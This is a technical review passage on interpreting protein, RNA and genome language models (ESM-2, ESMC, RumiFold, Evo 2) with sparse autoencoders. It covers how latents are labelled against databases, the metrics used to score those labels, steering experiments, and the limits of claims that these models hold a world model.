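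*Two Stages of Folding* (2026) studies the folding trunk of ESMFold and related structure predictors by patching activations from a hairpin in one protein into a helical region of another. Such experiments can show how a predictor builds a structure, but they don't explain how ESM-2 predicts contacts, because ESM-2 runs before the trunk.

### Whether RNA models memorise

RNA also folds, and its bases coevolve when they pair. *Detecting and quantifying overparametrization in RNA language models with REDIAL* (Teng, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found the categorical Jacobian too noisy for RNA language models and attributes this to RNA's alphabet, which gives only four scores per position instead of twenty. The paper's method, REDIAL, makes the same kind of mutations but measures the change in the model's activations, which contain hundreds of numbers at each position.

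Their clearest example of memorisation comes from RhoFold+, a structure predictor built on the language model RNA-FM. They tested it on HIV-1 TAR, a short piece of the virus's RNA with many structures in databases. REDIAL found no sign of coevolution in RNA-FM for this sequence, and RhoFold+'s alignment contained only 19 sequences, all exact fragments of the original. RhoFold+ still predicted the structure correctly, with or without the alignment. But it predicted that an RNA rich in A and U, which has no published structure, would be a straight chain. Those two bases pair readily, and earlier experiments indicate that this RNA folds.

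RhoFold+ had therefore probably memorized the structure of TAR instead of applying rules of base pairing. Two hand-picked RNAs can't show how often this happens. Zhang and colleagues attribute a different kind of memorization to ESM-2. RhoFold+ was trained on structures and seems to have recalled that of one molecule, whereas ESM-2 wasn't trained on structures and would have to rely on statistics from many related sequences.

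The evidence that RNA language models memorise training sequences is indirect. Teng and colleagues estimate that models of this size can memorise about 300 million bits, while the contacts of all known RNA families would take only 8.8 million. The smaller figure rests on the rough assumption of one bit per coupling. They also found that StructRFM, another RNA model, performed almost as well without the first six of its twelve layers. Both results suggest that the models have spare capacity, and Teng and colleagues argue that such models may use it to memorise training sequences. They did not test whether either model can reproduce particular training sequences, which would be more direct evidence.

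## Labelling thousands of features in the ESM protein models

Nainani and colleagues could describe only a minority of the latents in their two contact circuits, and they did so by looking at the proteins that activated each one. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) for a protein model has thousands of latents, too many to study this way. But unlike ordinary text, proteins have a catalogue of what many of their parts do. Swiss-Prot, the expert-reviewed section of the UniProt database, records where the known binding sites, domains and other features lie in each protein. A program can compare these positions with the positions where a latent is active, and name the latent after the feature it matches best.

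### Following one latent to its label

Simon and Zou (2024) developed this procedure in *InterPLM* using the smallest ESM-2 model, which has 8 million weights, six layers and 320 numbers in each activation. They ran five million proteins through the model and trained 20 SAEs on each layer, each with 10,240 latents but different settings. They then ran 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins through the model, divided each latent's activity by its highest value on these proteins, and split the proteins into two halves. They used one half to find matches between latents and 433 Swiss-Prot concepts, and the other half to test those matches.

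One latent in the fourth layer, number 7653, is active at two positions in tyrosine recombinases, a family of enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. It is active nowhere else in the test proteins, so its precision is perfect. But Swiss-Prot marks the whole recombinase domain, which is hundreds of amino acids long. If recall means the share of those amino acids on which the latent is active, it comes to only 0.011. Simon and Zou therefore count precision by amino acid and recall by domain:

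$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{active amino acids inside annotated domains}}{\text{all active amino acids}},$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{annotated domains with an active amino acid}}{\text{all annotated domains}}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

The latent activates on two amino acids in each of the 45 recombinases in the test set, so its recall and F1 score both rise to 1.

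A latent counts as active when its value exceeds a threshold. Simon and Zou tried five thresholds for each latent-concept pair and kept the best. They counted a latent as interpretable if its F1 score for a concept was above 0.5 in both halves of the data. The second half is needed because 10,240 latents and 433 concepts make 4.4 million pairs, and some will match by luck.

Counting recall by domain can give crude latents high scores. A latent that responded to every cysteine would activate in nearly every long domain and get a high recall for all of them, so only its low precision would keep it from getting a misleading label. Simon and Zou checked for this problem by shuffling the weights of ESM-2 and training SAEs on the shuffled model. Hundreds of the new latents responded to particular amino acids, but none passed the test for a biological concept. This check could miss a milder form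 of the problem, since helices, for example, are rich in certain amino acids. *Structure, Not Sequence* therefore adds a control for amino-acid identity when it interprets latents in ESMFold's trunk.

### When the annotation is missing

Precision counts any activity outside an annotated region as an error, even if the mistake is in the annotation. Suppose the test proteins contain 12 copies of the Nudix box, a short motif found in a family of enzymes. One latent is active on a single amino acid in each copy and nowhere else, so it is a perfect detector. A worse latent is active on the same 12 amino acids and also on four in unrelated proteins. The table shows their scores when Swiss-Prot has annotated all, nine or three of the copies.

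| Latent | Copies annotated | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 12 of 12 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Worse | 12 of 12 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Perfect | 9 of 12 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Perfect | 3 of 12 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.40 |

With three annotations missing, the perfect latent looks exactly like the worse one. With nine missing, it fails the test. Recall stays at 1 throughout because a copy that nobody has annotated is left out of the count. If the database has annotated a fraction $q$ of the copies, the score of a perfect latent is

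$$F_1 = \frac{2q}{1+q},$$

which exceeds 0.5 only when $q$ is greater than one third. A latent can therefore get a label only if biologists have already recorded a fair share of what it detects.

Latent 939 responds to one amino acid in the Nudix box, and all but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix annotation. The exception was a protein with the database code B2GFH1, but Simon and Zou found a Nudix motif listed for it in InterPro, another protein database. They found a similar missing annotation for a domain called peptidase S1. A third latent suggested where certain enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium, but no other database listed these binding sites, and Simon and Zou say that further work is needed to validate them.

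### Whether latents beat single neurons

In the best layer, 2,548 latents passed the test, and they matched as many as 143 concepts. When Simon and Zou scored the activation's 320 numbers the same way, at most 46 passed in any layer, covering 15 concepts. They call the difference strong evidence that the model stores its features in superposition.

The SAE has 32 times as many candidates, so its lead is smaller when measured as a share of the total, with 25 percent of the latents passing compared with 14 percent of the single numbers. The count of concepts is better evidence, though a larger dictionary also has more chances to match each concept.

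Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, compared Simon and Zou's latents with other single units. For each of 110 Swiss-Prot concepts, they chose the unit that best separated amino acids with the concept from amino acids without it in the same proteins, so a unit couldn't succeed just by recognising the protein. They scored each unit by the probability that it ranks a random amino acid with the concept above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

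By this measure, the latents have almost no advantage over individual activation dimensions or MLP neurons. In the 8-million-weight ESM-2, the best latents averaged 0.845, the best activation dimensions 0.833, and the MLP neurons 0.877. In the 650-million-weight version, the latents and activation dimensions tied at 0.872, and the MLP neurons averaged 0.850.

The two scores reward different behaviour. The recombinase latent is active on about 1.1 percent of the amino acids in its domain and none outside it, so its score on the second test would be

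$$0.011 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.989 \approx 0.51,$$

barely better than guessing, although its F1 score is perfect. Simon and Zou's rule suits latents that pick out a few amino acids in a large domain, and the ranking test suits units that respond to the whole of it. Neither is wrong, but a claim that latents are much easier to interpret than neurons depends on which rule the researcher uses.

Hinjos and Urcelay also trained another network to model the distribution of ESM-2's activations. Its best single units outscored the best SAE latents on 104 of the 110 concepts in the smaller model. But for 94 of those 104, a probe that combined 20 latents did as well as the best single unit, so the SAE had preserved the information but spread it across several latents. The number of latents that match a concept therefore depends on how the SAE divides the activations, which also varies with the random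 seed.

### Families, functions and whole proteins

Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, also trained SAEs on ESM-2 and built InterProt, a tool for viewing where latents are active on a protein's sequence and structure. They sorted the latents by whether they respond to many kinds of protein or only to one family. They also trained probes on the latents to predict properties such as how well a protein withstands heat and where in the cell it ends up, and looked at which latents the probes relied on.

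A family-specific latent is easy to label but hard to interpret. Members of an enzyme family tend to share a fold, an active site and a chemical reaction, so a latent that responds only to that family will match the annotations for all three. The match doesn't show which of them the latent represents, or whether it represents only a stretch of sequence that the family has inherited. The same uncertainty remained over contact prediction, where ESM-2 might have recognised a motif or a whole domain.

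In *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*, Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025) applied SAEs and transcoders to ESM-2's activations at each amino acid and to a single summary of the whole protein. According to Hinjos and Urcelay, the study tests latents for enrichment in Gene Ontology terms, a standard vocabulary for what proteins do. A latent is enriched for a term if the proteins that activate it share that term more often than expected by chance. This could be true even if the latent is not active near the amino acids that perform the function. MIT's news article about the study, *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*, gives the example of expanding 480 neurons to 20,000 nodes. It also describes the study as the first to use SAEs on protein language models, although Simon and Zou had posted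 their own work doing so in 2024.

The totals from these studies can't be ranked against Simon and Zou's because they count latents that passed different tests. One test is whether a latent matches a marked domain, another is whether it identifies a family, and a third is whether its proteins share a function.

### Descriptions written by language models

Swiss-Prot concepts label fewer than 20 percent of the latents across the six layers Simon and Zou studied. To describe the rest, they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose language model from Anthropic. For each of 1,200 randomly chosen latents, they gave Claude a set of proteins that activated the latent to different degrees, along with the positions involved and the proteins' database records. Claude wrote a description of the latent, then used it to predict how strongly other proteins would activate the latent, given their records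 but not their activity. The median correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.72.

This tests the descriptions, since a vague one would predict poorly. But the test uses only one number for each protein, the latent's highest activity, so a description can succeed by naming the right protein family even if it is wrong about which amino acids the latent responds to. Claude also made its predictions from database records. One latent responds to a spiral structure called a hexapeptide beta helix, which has no Swiss-Prot annotation and occurs in proteins with varied functions. Claude's description of this latent predicted activity less accurately than the descriptions of two latents for well-known motifs.

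Biohub, a nonprofit research organisation, has applied automatic description to a much larger model, the version of ESMC with 6 billion weights. Biohub now develops the ESMC family, which EvolutionaryScale introduced as ESM Cambrian. Candido, Hayes and colleagues described the latest work in a 2026 preprint, *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*. Their main SAE takes its input from layer 60 and has 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at each amino acid. AI agents summarised each latent in words by mapping it onto known biology from protein databases, according to Biohub's *A world model of protein biology*.

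Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) used a stricter labelling rule in *RumiFold*. RumiFold is Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose language model, to which they added weights trained to fold proteins. It receives ESMC's activations for a protein, folds the protein, and stores the intermediate results for each amino acid in a memory that it can consult when answering questions about the protein's function. Lu and colleagues trained SAEs on this memory and on the ESMC activations, and labelled a latent only if it predicted a Swiss-Prot concept on new proteins better than an untrained dictionary of the same size.

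| Study | Activations | Latents | Rule for a label | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Zou | ESM-2, 8 million weights | 10,240 | F1 above 0.5 in both halves | up to 25% in a layer |
| Lu and colleagues | ESMC, 6 billion weights | 16,384 | better than an untrained dictionary | 21.3% |
| Lu and colleagues | RumiFold's memory | 16,384 | better than an untrained dictionary | 13.7% |
| Biohub | ESMC, 6 billion weights | 16,384 | an AI agent wrote a description | all |

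In the untrained dictionary, 1.1 percent of latents matched concepts. The two rows for ESMC use different layers, but the gap between 21 percent and all of the latents comes at least partly from the rule, because an agent that must describe every latent will produce a description even when the evidence is poor. Biohub's *ESMC SAE Overview*, the guide to these SAEs, gives no figure for how accurate the descriptions are.

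The same guide explains that the number of latents is also a choice. With a small dictionary, a single latent might respond to every site that binds a metal. A larger one may have separate latents for zinc fingers, iron–sulphur clusters and calcium-binding loops. Biohub offers dictionaries for one layer in sizes from 8,192 to 131,072 latents, and none of these sizes is a count of the features in ESMC.

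### Whether changing a latent changes the protein

Simon and Zou tested whether ESM-2's predictions depend on its latents, using a case where the right result is easy to recognise. Collagen has a glycine at every third position, and three latents in ESM-2 respond to this repeating pattern. The researchers gave the model the sequence MGPP_PP, with the fifth amino acid hidden, and raised each of the three latents only at the glycine (G). The model then gave glycine a higher probability at the hidden position, three places further on. In longer sequences, the effect continued for several repeats and weakened with distance.

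For comparison, the researchers also raised three latents that respond to glycine in general, which affected only the position where they intervened. The repeating latents therefore influence the model as their label suggests. The pattern is about as simple as a protein pattern can be, though, and Simon and Zou acknowledge that steering towards more complex features is hard to do and to check.

Zinc fingers are a more demanding target because a few amino acids must be spaced correctly to hold a zinc ion and keep a small domain folded. *Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that changing latents in the smallest ESM-2 model steered generated sequences towards zinc-finger domains. Hinjos and Urcelay tried to steer the same model towards zinc fingers and three other structures, and succeeded with only one of the four.

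For each structure, they took the latent with the highest F1 score for the matching Swiss-Prot annotation and fixed its value. If $z$ stands for the original latents, $z'$ for the latents after this change and $D$ for the SAE's decoder, the new activation is

$$\tilde h = h + D(z') - D(z).$$

The intervention changes the chosen latent's contribution and keeps everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. The researchers started from short random sequences, had ESM-2 rewrite the sequence in each of 100 rounds, and kept the version in which the latent was most active. They then predicted its structure with ESMFold and searched that structure for the target.

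Only helices became consistently more common. Coiled coils appeared to increase because the detection program miscounted ordinary helices as coiled coils. The zinc-finger latent had the best F1 score of the four, 0.907, but never produced a zinc finger that passed Hinjos and Urcelay's checks, although a finer statistical score showed the sequences becoming more like zinc fingers. They suggest that a helix depends mostly on neighbouring amino acids, which a change at each position can influence, whereas the other structures need distant amino acids to match each other.

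The two zinc-finger results may conflict because the studies used different SAEs and because Hinjos and Urcelay accepted a zinc finger only if two separate sequence searches agreed. Their failure still shows that a latent can detect zinc fingers very well but work poorly for making the model generate them. Generating one may also depend on other latents.

### Keeping edited activations realistic

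Steering can also fail by pushing activations outside their normal range. Hinjos and Urcelay tried to correct this with the network they had trained on ESM-2's activations, which they call a generative latent prior. To train it, they mixed a real activation $h$ with random noise $\epsilon$ in proportions set by $t$,

$$h_t = (1-t)\,h + t\,\epsilon,$$

and had the network predict $\epsilon - h$, the direction from the activation to the noise. Following that direction backwards removes the noise. After steering, they added some noise to the edited activation and let the network remove it, which tends to return the activation to the normal range and keep most of the intended change.

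The correction was tested on three properties that can be calculated from a protein's sequence: how strongly it repels water, its electric charge and its instability index. For each property, the steering direction was the difference between the average activations for proteins in the top and bottom quarters. Without the correction, steering up and steering down had nearly the same effect except at the greatest strength. The correction made the two effects clearly different for all three properties.

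However, the procedure rewrote a large part of each protein, and ESMFold's confidence in the structure ended at the same mediocre level whatever the starting protein, with or without the correction. When the researchers ran the finished sequences through ESM-2 again, the activations of the corrected ones were no more typical than those of the others. Hinjos and Urcelay blame the amount of rewriting more than the prior. They also point out that earlier steering studies had not checked whether their sequences would fold. A property like water repellence depends only on which amino acids a protein contains, so a model can increase it while ruining the fold.

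*RumiFold* describes a similar lack of precision in a larger model. Lu and colleagues calculated a direction for each of five functions by subtracting the average memory of proteins without the function from that of proteins with it. Adding the direction for RNA binding made RumiFold assign this function to 76 percent of proteins that lack it. The direction for ATP binding had the weakest effect, at 9 percent. After these edits, RumiFold kept between 14 and 57 percent of the functions it had assigned before, compared with 84 to 89 percent when the researchers added a random direction of the same size.

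In a separate analysis, they removed a function's direction from the memory of proteins that have the function. RumiFold still identified the function in 88 percent of these proteins, so the direction can influence the answer, but the model also stores the information elsewhere.

Lu and colleagues ran these experiments with directions they had calculated from known functions. They did not remove or add any of the latents that their SAEs found, and they say their labels for those latents "are descriptions and not causal tests". The same caveat applies to most large catalogues of protein latents. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) steered structural properties in the 3-billion-weight ESM-2 on which ESMFold is built, but successfully intervening on some latents doesn't test the labels of thousands of others.

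### Latents that go silent in damaged proteins

Laboratory measurements of mutations provide another way to check labels. In deep mutational scanning, researchers make thousands of versions of a protein, most with a single amino acid changed, and measure how well each one works. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compares these measurements with latents that match functional annotations, such as the one for ATP-binding sites. It counts the positions at which a mutation lowers a latent below its level in the normal protein. The more positions a mutation affected in this way, the more function the protein had lost in the laboratory.

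The agreement is informative because the SAEs had no access to the laboratory results. In five sets of measurements on kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other proteins, the silenced positions were concentrated in subdomain IX, a region where damage is known to impair these enzymes.

The mutation changed the latent and the protein together, and nobody changed the latent alone, so the result doesn't show that ESM-2 uses the latent to score mutations. Evolution also tends to preserve the amino acids that a protein most needs. A mutation at such a position will have a low probability under ESM-2, disturb many of the model's activations and damage the protein, whether or not the latent's label is right. ESM-2's probabilities already predict the effects of mutations to some degree. The labels would have more support if a silenced latent predicted which function a protein had lost,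 for example its ability to bind ATP rather than its stability.

Lu and colleagues came closer to separating the two in RumiFold. When they replaced an enzyme's catalytic amino acids and two neighbours on each side with alanine, RumiFold stopped classifying 32 percent of 1,448 enzymes as catalytic. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen amino acids had this effect on 3 percent. They then kept the mutated sequence but restored what the model had originally stored at the catalytic positions, and RumiFold again classified 90 percent of the affected enzymes as catalytic. Restoring what it had stored at other positions recovered only 3 percent. The classification therefore depends on what the model stores at the catalytic positions. But RumiFold responds much less well to the single mutations that laboratories usually study. Its classification changed for 12 percent of single mutations known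 to reduce or abolish activity, compared with 7 percent of those with no known effect.

### The claim of a world model

Biohub (2026) announced ESMC as part of "a world model of protein biology". A world model usually means an internal representation of how something works, which a system can use to predict cases unlike those it has seen. Like EvolutionaryScale, Biohub argues that a model learns the rules of protein biology by being trained to predict the sequences that evolution has preserved.

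The main evidence comes from laboratory experiments. Biohub's researchers used ESMFold2, a structure predictor built on ESMC, to design proteins that bind to five targets important in cancer and immunology. Depending on the target, 36 to 88 percent of the small designs bound successfully, as did 15 to 29 percent of the designs based on antibodies. The successful designs had little similarity to sequences in public databases.

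This is strong evidence that the system can design binders, because the designs bound in a test tube, which a database match alone could not show. It is weaker evidence about what ESMC has learned. ESMFold2 adds a large structure-predicting component to ESMC, so the success reflects both. The designs also came from running ESMFold2 in reverse, from a desired structure to a sequence, rather than from choosing latents. A system with very good statistics about which surfaces fit together might design binders just as well as one that had learned the underlying physics.

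We can't tell from the SAEs which of these possibilities is true. The SAEs show that many of the categories biologists use can be read from ESMC's activations, but a model could represent all of these categories and still lack the rules that connect them. The older ESM-2 seems to lack at least some of the rules, since the structures that ESMFold predicts from it keep their shape even when pieces they need are removed, and renaming the amino acids destroys its contact maps. ESMC is newer and larger, so those results may not apply to it. Researchers could test the claim by repeating both experiments on ESMC. They could also suppress a latent for disulphide bonds, which join two cysteines, and check whether the model lowers the probability of both cysteines without changing its predictions for the rest of the protein.

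Biohub sometimes claims more for the latents than this evidence supports. In the notice for its webinar *ESMC Interpretability and the ESM Atlas*, it offers to show researchers "the specific features responsible for a protein's function". A protein's function depends on its atoms, whereas a latent is part of the model and is responsible, at most, for what the model predicts about the protein. The latents may still help researchers find related proteins. Biohub has used them to organise an atlas of 6.8 billion sequences, and it reports links between gene-editing enzymes in distant branches of life that were missing from existing databases.

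### Labels for biology that nobody knows

Many researchers study protein models hoping to learn new biology, but labelling by annotation helps least with that. A latent for an undiscovered kind of binding site has no match in Swiss-Prot, so this method cannot distinguish it from a latent that responds to noise or to an accident of how the SAE divided the activations. Even known biology is sparsely annotated in places. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, the main database of short functional motifs in complex organisms had only about 350 entries in 2025.

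Known biology also influences earlier steps. Simon and Zou left out concepts that were rare in their sample. They also chose among the 20 SAEs for each layer by how well the best latents matched Swiss-Prot concepts, so they would have passed over an SAE that captured more unknown biology but less known biology. Claude and Biohub's agents both used database records to write their descriptions. An agent that has learned to explain latents by known families will tend to explain a new latent the same way.

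One way around this is to use labels that don't depend on what a curator has noticed. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) labels latents of the smallest ESM-2 by geometry, and it keeps only one protein from each group of nearly identical ones so that large families don't dominate. Geometric labels can cover proteins that nobody has studied in the laboratory, as long as there is a structure to measure. But they describe a region's shape, so a researcher would still have to find out what the region does.

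Adams and colleagues give the usual reply to the circularity, that an unlabelled latent can suggest an experiment. This is reasonable, because a hypothesis can come from anywhere if someone then tests it. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, for example, looked for latents that were more active in heat-resistant nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Some latents pointed to known causes of stability, such as disulphide bonds. Others pointed to amino acids that nobody had linked to stability, and the study presents these as candidates.

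These suggestions lack laboratory confirmation. The two missing annotations that Simon and Zou settled were already in another database. The mutation measurements in the loss-of-function study support labels for functions that biologists already knew about. Biohub's binders worked in the laboratory, but those experiments didn't test what any latent means. None of these results confirms a biological function that researchers first found through an unlabelled latent.

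Lu and colleagues describe two proteins that show what such a confirmation would involve. They studied these proteins by changing RumiFold's input and memory, not by using SAE latents. The function of human TMEM68 was unknown until 2023, when experiments showed that the protein makes a type of fat and stops working if a particular histidine changes. RumiFold had no annotation of that site, yet it gave this histidine more attention than any of the protein's other 323 amino acids when it named the function. Erasing the histidine from RumiFold's memory lowered the probability of the answer "catalytic" from 0.85 to 0.65. A biologist could have picked out the same histidine by comparing TMEM68 with related enzymes, and Lu and colleagues say the case is not a discovery.

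The other protein, DORIP1, attaches to a dopamine receptor, and nobody has established whether it is an enzyme. RumiFold's written answer predicted that the mouse version could cut other proteins. This prediction depended most on a cysteine at position 57 and less on a histidine at position 265. These two amino acids are far apart in the sequence but close together in the predicted structure, as they would be in a working active site. However, a separate classifier attached to RumiFold gave the same activity a low score. The prediction has no experimental support so far, but someone could test it by making the protein and measuring whether replacing the cysteine stops any cutting.

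## What Evo 2 represents about genomes and what tests can show it knows

Someone labelling the latents of a protein model can look up what many parts of a protein do. Genomes are far longer, and much of their DNA has no known role. This makes Evo 2, a genome model that the nonprofit Arc Institute and its collaborators released in February 2025, harder to interpret than the protein model ESM-2. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* describes how Brixi, Durrant and colleagues built the model, which latents they found in it and how they tested what it can do.

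Evo 2 predicts the next base of a DNA sequence. Its main versions have 7 billion and 40 billion weights and were trained on 2.4 trillion and 9.3 trillion bases, respectively. The data came from bacteria, archaea, viruses that infect bacteria, and eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as plants and animals). Eukaryotic genomes supplied about 7.0 of the 8.8 trillion bases in the collection. The developers first trained the model on sequences of at most 8,192 bases, then lengthened them in stages to about a million. Evo 2 combines the attention used in transformers with convolutions, which use learned filters to mix activations from different positions.

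Large genomes contain long stretches of repetitive DNA, so the developers reduced the weight of these stretches in the loss:

$$L = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_t w_t\,\bigl[-\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\bigr],$$

where $w_t$ is 0.1 for a base in a repetitive region and 1 for any other base, and $Z$ is the sum of these weights. If half the bases in a batch are repetitive, they carry only 9 percent of the total weight.

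Evo 2's developers used existing annotations to prepare its training data, although Brixi and colleagues write that the model learns "from DNA sequence alone". For the first 3 trillion bases of training, they marked repetitive DNA for the model by writing it in lowercase letters. They gave DNA around known genes a larger share of the data. In eukaryotes, a gene's exons, the parts that remain in the finished RNA, are separated by introns, which the cell cuts out. For one part of the training data, the developers extracted the exons of each gene with 32 bases on either side and joined them with a special symbol. In the later stages of training, they inserted tags that gave the lineage of bacteria, archaea and their viruses, from domain to species.

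The training loss excluded the symbols and tags, so Evo 2 was not trained to predict them, but it could use them to predict the bases that followed. Its training data therefore contained hints about exon boundaries and ancestry, and researchers later found information about both in its activations.

### Why DNA is harder to label than protein

A protein's function usually depends on particular amino acids at particular positions, and evolution tends to preserve them. In regulatory DNA, which controls when and where genes are active, evolution mainly preserves the level of activity. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) explains that many different sequences can produce similar activity, so comparing related species reveals only weak constraints on individual bases. The same sequence can also have different effects in different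 types of cell, so a researcher labeling regulatory DNA may need to specify the cell type as well as the sequence.

The functional parts of a genome are also rare. Because DNA has four letters, a given pattern of six bases occurs by chance about once in every 4,096 positions, or some 730,000 times in a genome of 3 billion bases. A latent that detects the pattern perfectly will be active at all of these places, whether or not they have a function. Nagai and colleagues argue that background DNA also dominates the loss when a model learns to reconstruct genomes, and that such models often represent human regulatory regions less informatively than models trained on laboratory measurements. Brixi and colleagues found that a model trained on raw eukaryotic genomes with long contexts did poorly on later tasks, so they favoured DNA near genes in training.

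Another difficulty is that a regulatory element can act on a distant gene, so a label such as "enhancer" is incomplete without the gene it controls. Brixi and colleagues tested whether Evo 2 can use distant sequence by hiding 100 random bases in up to a million bases of random DNA and repeating them at the end. They mutated the hidden copy and measured the effect on Evo 2's predictions for the repeated one, using a version of the categorical Jacobian that Zhang and colleagues had applied to ESM-2. Evo 2 passed the test even at a million bases. This shows that it can copy over long distances, but not that it connects a gene with its regulatory elements.

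Ancestry complicates the labels further. Species differ in how often they use each base and in which codon, or three-base unit, they prefer when several specify the same amino acid. A latent that simply responds to DNA rich in G and C will look like a gene detector in a genome whose genes contain more G and C than the DNA between them, and like a species detector in a comparison of two species with different amounts of G and C. To find out which label is better, a researcher has to test the latent on several species and on sequences that vary one property at a time.

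### How the latents got their labels

The interpretability company Goodfire worked with the Arc Institute to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the smaller Evo 2 model. According to *Interpreting Evo 2*, the researchers tried several of the 32 layers and chose layer 26 because its latents looked the most biologically interesting. The SAE turned the 4,096 numbers in each activation into 32,768 latents, and the researchers trained it on a billion bases, half of them eukaryotic. It kept the largest values across a whole batch, an average of 64 per base, instead of a fixed number for each base as an ordinary top-k SAE does. Complicated positions could therefore use more latents than simple ones.

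To find latents for a known concept, the researchers compared each latent's activity on DNA with and without the concept and picked the latents whose activity differed most. They then used a different check for each type of label.

| Label | How the researchers chose the latent | How they checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Viral insertion in a bacterial genome | Greatest difference between annotated insertions and nearby DNA in 100 genomes | Matched stretches of the same genomes; scrambled sequences |
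| Helix or sheet in the encoded protein | Highest average correlation with structures predicted for *E. coli* proteins | Comparison with predicted structures of selected proteins |
| Start or end of an exon | Weighted score on 50 human segments, then inspection by eye | 1,000 human genes; one mammoth gene |
| Mutation that disrupts a gene | Response to damaging but not milder mutations at 100 human sites | 500 separate sequences |
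| Binding site of a regulatory protein | Recurring pattern around active positions in 1,000 human promoters | Database of known binding patterns |

For exons and introns, the researchers gave each latent the score

$$S = \sum_i f_i\,(4m_i - 3),$$

where $f_i$ is the latent's activity at base $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 inside the annotated region and 0 outside. Activity inside therefore counts once in the latent's favour, and activity outside counts three times against it. A latent gets a positive score only if more than three quarters of its activity falls inside. The researchers looked through the highest-scoring latents and chose one each for coding sequence, introns, exon starts and exon ends. They then measured precision and recall on 1,000 human genes. For exon starts, however, they counted the first 25 bases of each exon as correct because that was roughly where the latent was active. The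 resulting F1 score partly measures how well they fitted the definition to the latent.

The same latents also marked the exons of a gene in the woolly mammoth, whose genome was not in Evo 2's training data. This is a useful check that the latents work beyond humans, but a weaker test of how Evo 2 handles unfamiliar DNA, because the training data included the African elephant and the researchers used the elephant's genes to work out where the mammoth's exons should be.

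The latents for helices and sheets are surprising in a model that never receives protein sequences. But the researchers chose these latents because they correlated with AlphaFold's predicted structures, and illustrated them on other predictions for the same bacterium. Helices are rich in certain amino acids, so a latent that activated on the codons for those amino acids would also correlate with helices, even if Evo 2 had learned nothing about protein shape.

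The researchers tested the mutation latent more carefully. A cell reads a gene three bases at a time, so deleting one base shifts every codon after it. The researchers introduced such deletions, early stop codons and milder mutations into human genes. They kept latents that were among the 20 most responsive to both the deletions and the early stop codons, but not to the milder mutations. Three remained, and they chose one and measured its accuracy on 500 sequences they hadn't used to find it. Because they changed the DNA themselves, they could tell that the mutation caused the latent to respond. This latent came from a second SAE, trained only on eukaryotic DNA, so it isn't in the main dictionary.

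For binding sites, the researchers collected the 31 bases around each active position in human promoters, the regions just before genes. They calculated how consistent each position was across these windows:

$$\text{information} = 2 + \sum_{b \in \{A,C,G,T\}} p_b \log_2 p_b,$$

where $p_b$ is the share of windows with base $b$ at that position. A position that always has the same base scores 2 bits, and one where all four are equally common scores 0. Some latents had sharp patterns that resembled the known binding sites of human regulatory proteins. The match concerns the sequence alone, and whether a protein actually binds there depends on the cell.

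### A viral latent that ignores the viral sequence

A prophage is a virus's DNA inserted into a bacterial genome. Latent 19746 activates on many prophages, including an old, inactive one in *E. coli*. It also activates on CRISPR arrays, where bacteria store short pieces of viral DNA, called spacers, between copies of a repeated sequence. This seemed to confirm the label, since both contain viral DNA.

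Brixi and colleagues then scrambled the spacers so that they no longer contained viral sequence, and the latent's activity pattern did not change. They conclude that Evo 2 associates spacers with viruses rather than having memorised particular viral sequences. The result does rule out memorised spacers as the explanation at this site, but it also means that the latent was not responding to viral sequence there. It may have responded to the repeated layout of the array, in which case "viral DNA" describes what biologists know about such arrays better than what the latent detects.

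The latent was also active in some regions that an annotation program had not marked as viral. The three regions where it was most active contained genes common in prophages, such as those for integrases, which insert DNA into a genome. These regions could be prophages that the program missed, or the latent could respond to such genes wherever they occur. As with missing annotations in protein databases, the latent's activity alone can't show which explanation is correct.

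*LAMBDA*, an independent benchmark for prophage detection, found that latent 19746 marked prophages cleanly in some genomes, but in others its activity was noisy or mostly outside prophages. On the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, the latent averaged 0.636 after its activity was grouped into regions, and a neural network classifier based on Evo 2 averaged 0.680. The latent is a fairly good detector considering that nobody trained it for the task, but it doesn't correspond exactly to what biologists call a prophage.

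### What the labels still lack

Brixi and colleagues trained the SAE to understand why Evo 2 predicts so well, but in their checks they never changed a latent to see whether the predictions changed. By the grades of evidence used for the other models, the latents show that biological properties can be read from the activations, but not that Evo 2 depends on those properties. Arc Institute writes on its *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer*, a public site for browsing the latents, that the SAE can control features to generate specific DNA sequences. Goodfire was more cautious at the time of the release, reporting "early signs of life" in steering Evo 2 towards new protein structures and saying that this was considerably harder than steering a language model.

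Work on other models of DNA and RNA has the same gap. *Genome-Factory* (2025), a toolkit for genome models, includes an SAE and relates its latents statistically to known properties of the sequence. The paper describes the SAE as an initial step, not a validated tool for biological discovery. In *SAE-RNA* (2026, first released in 2025), Kim and Nam trained SAEs on RiNALMo, an RNA language model with 650 million weights. They asked GPT-5, a general-purpose language model, to name the latents based on the sequences and structures that activated them.

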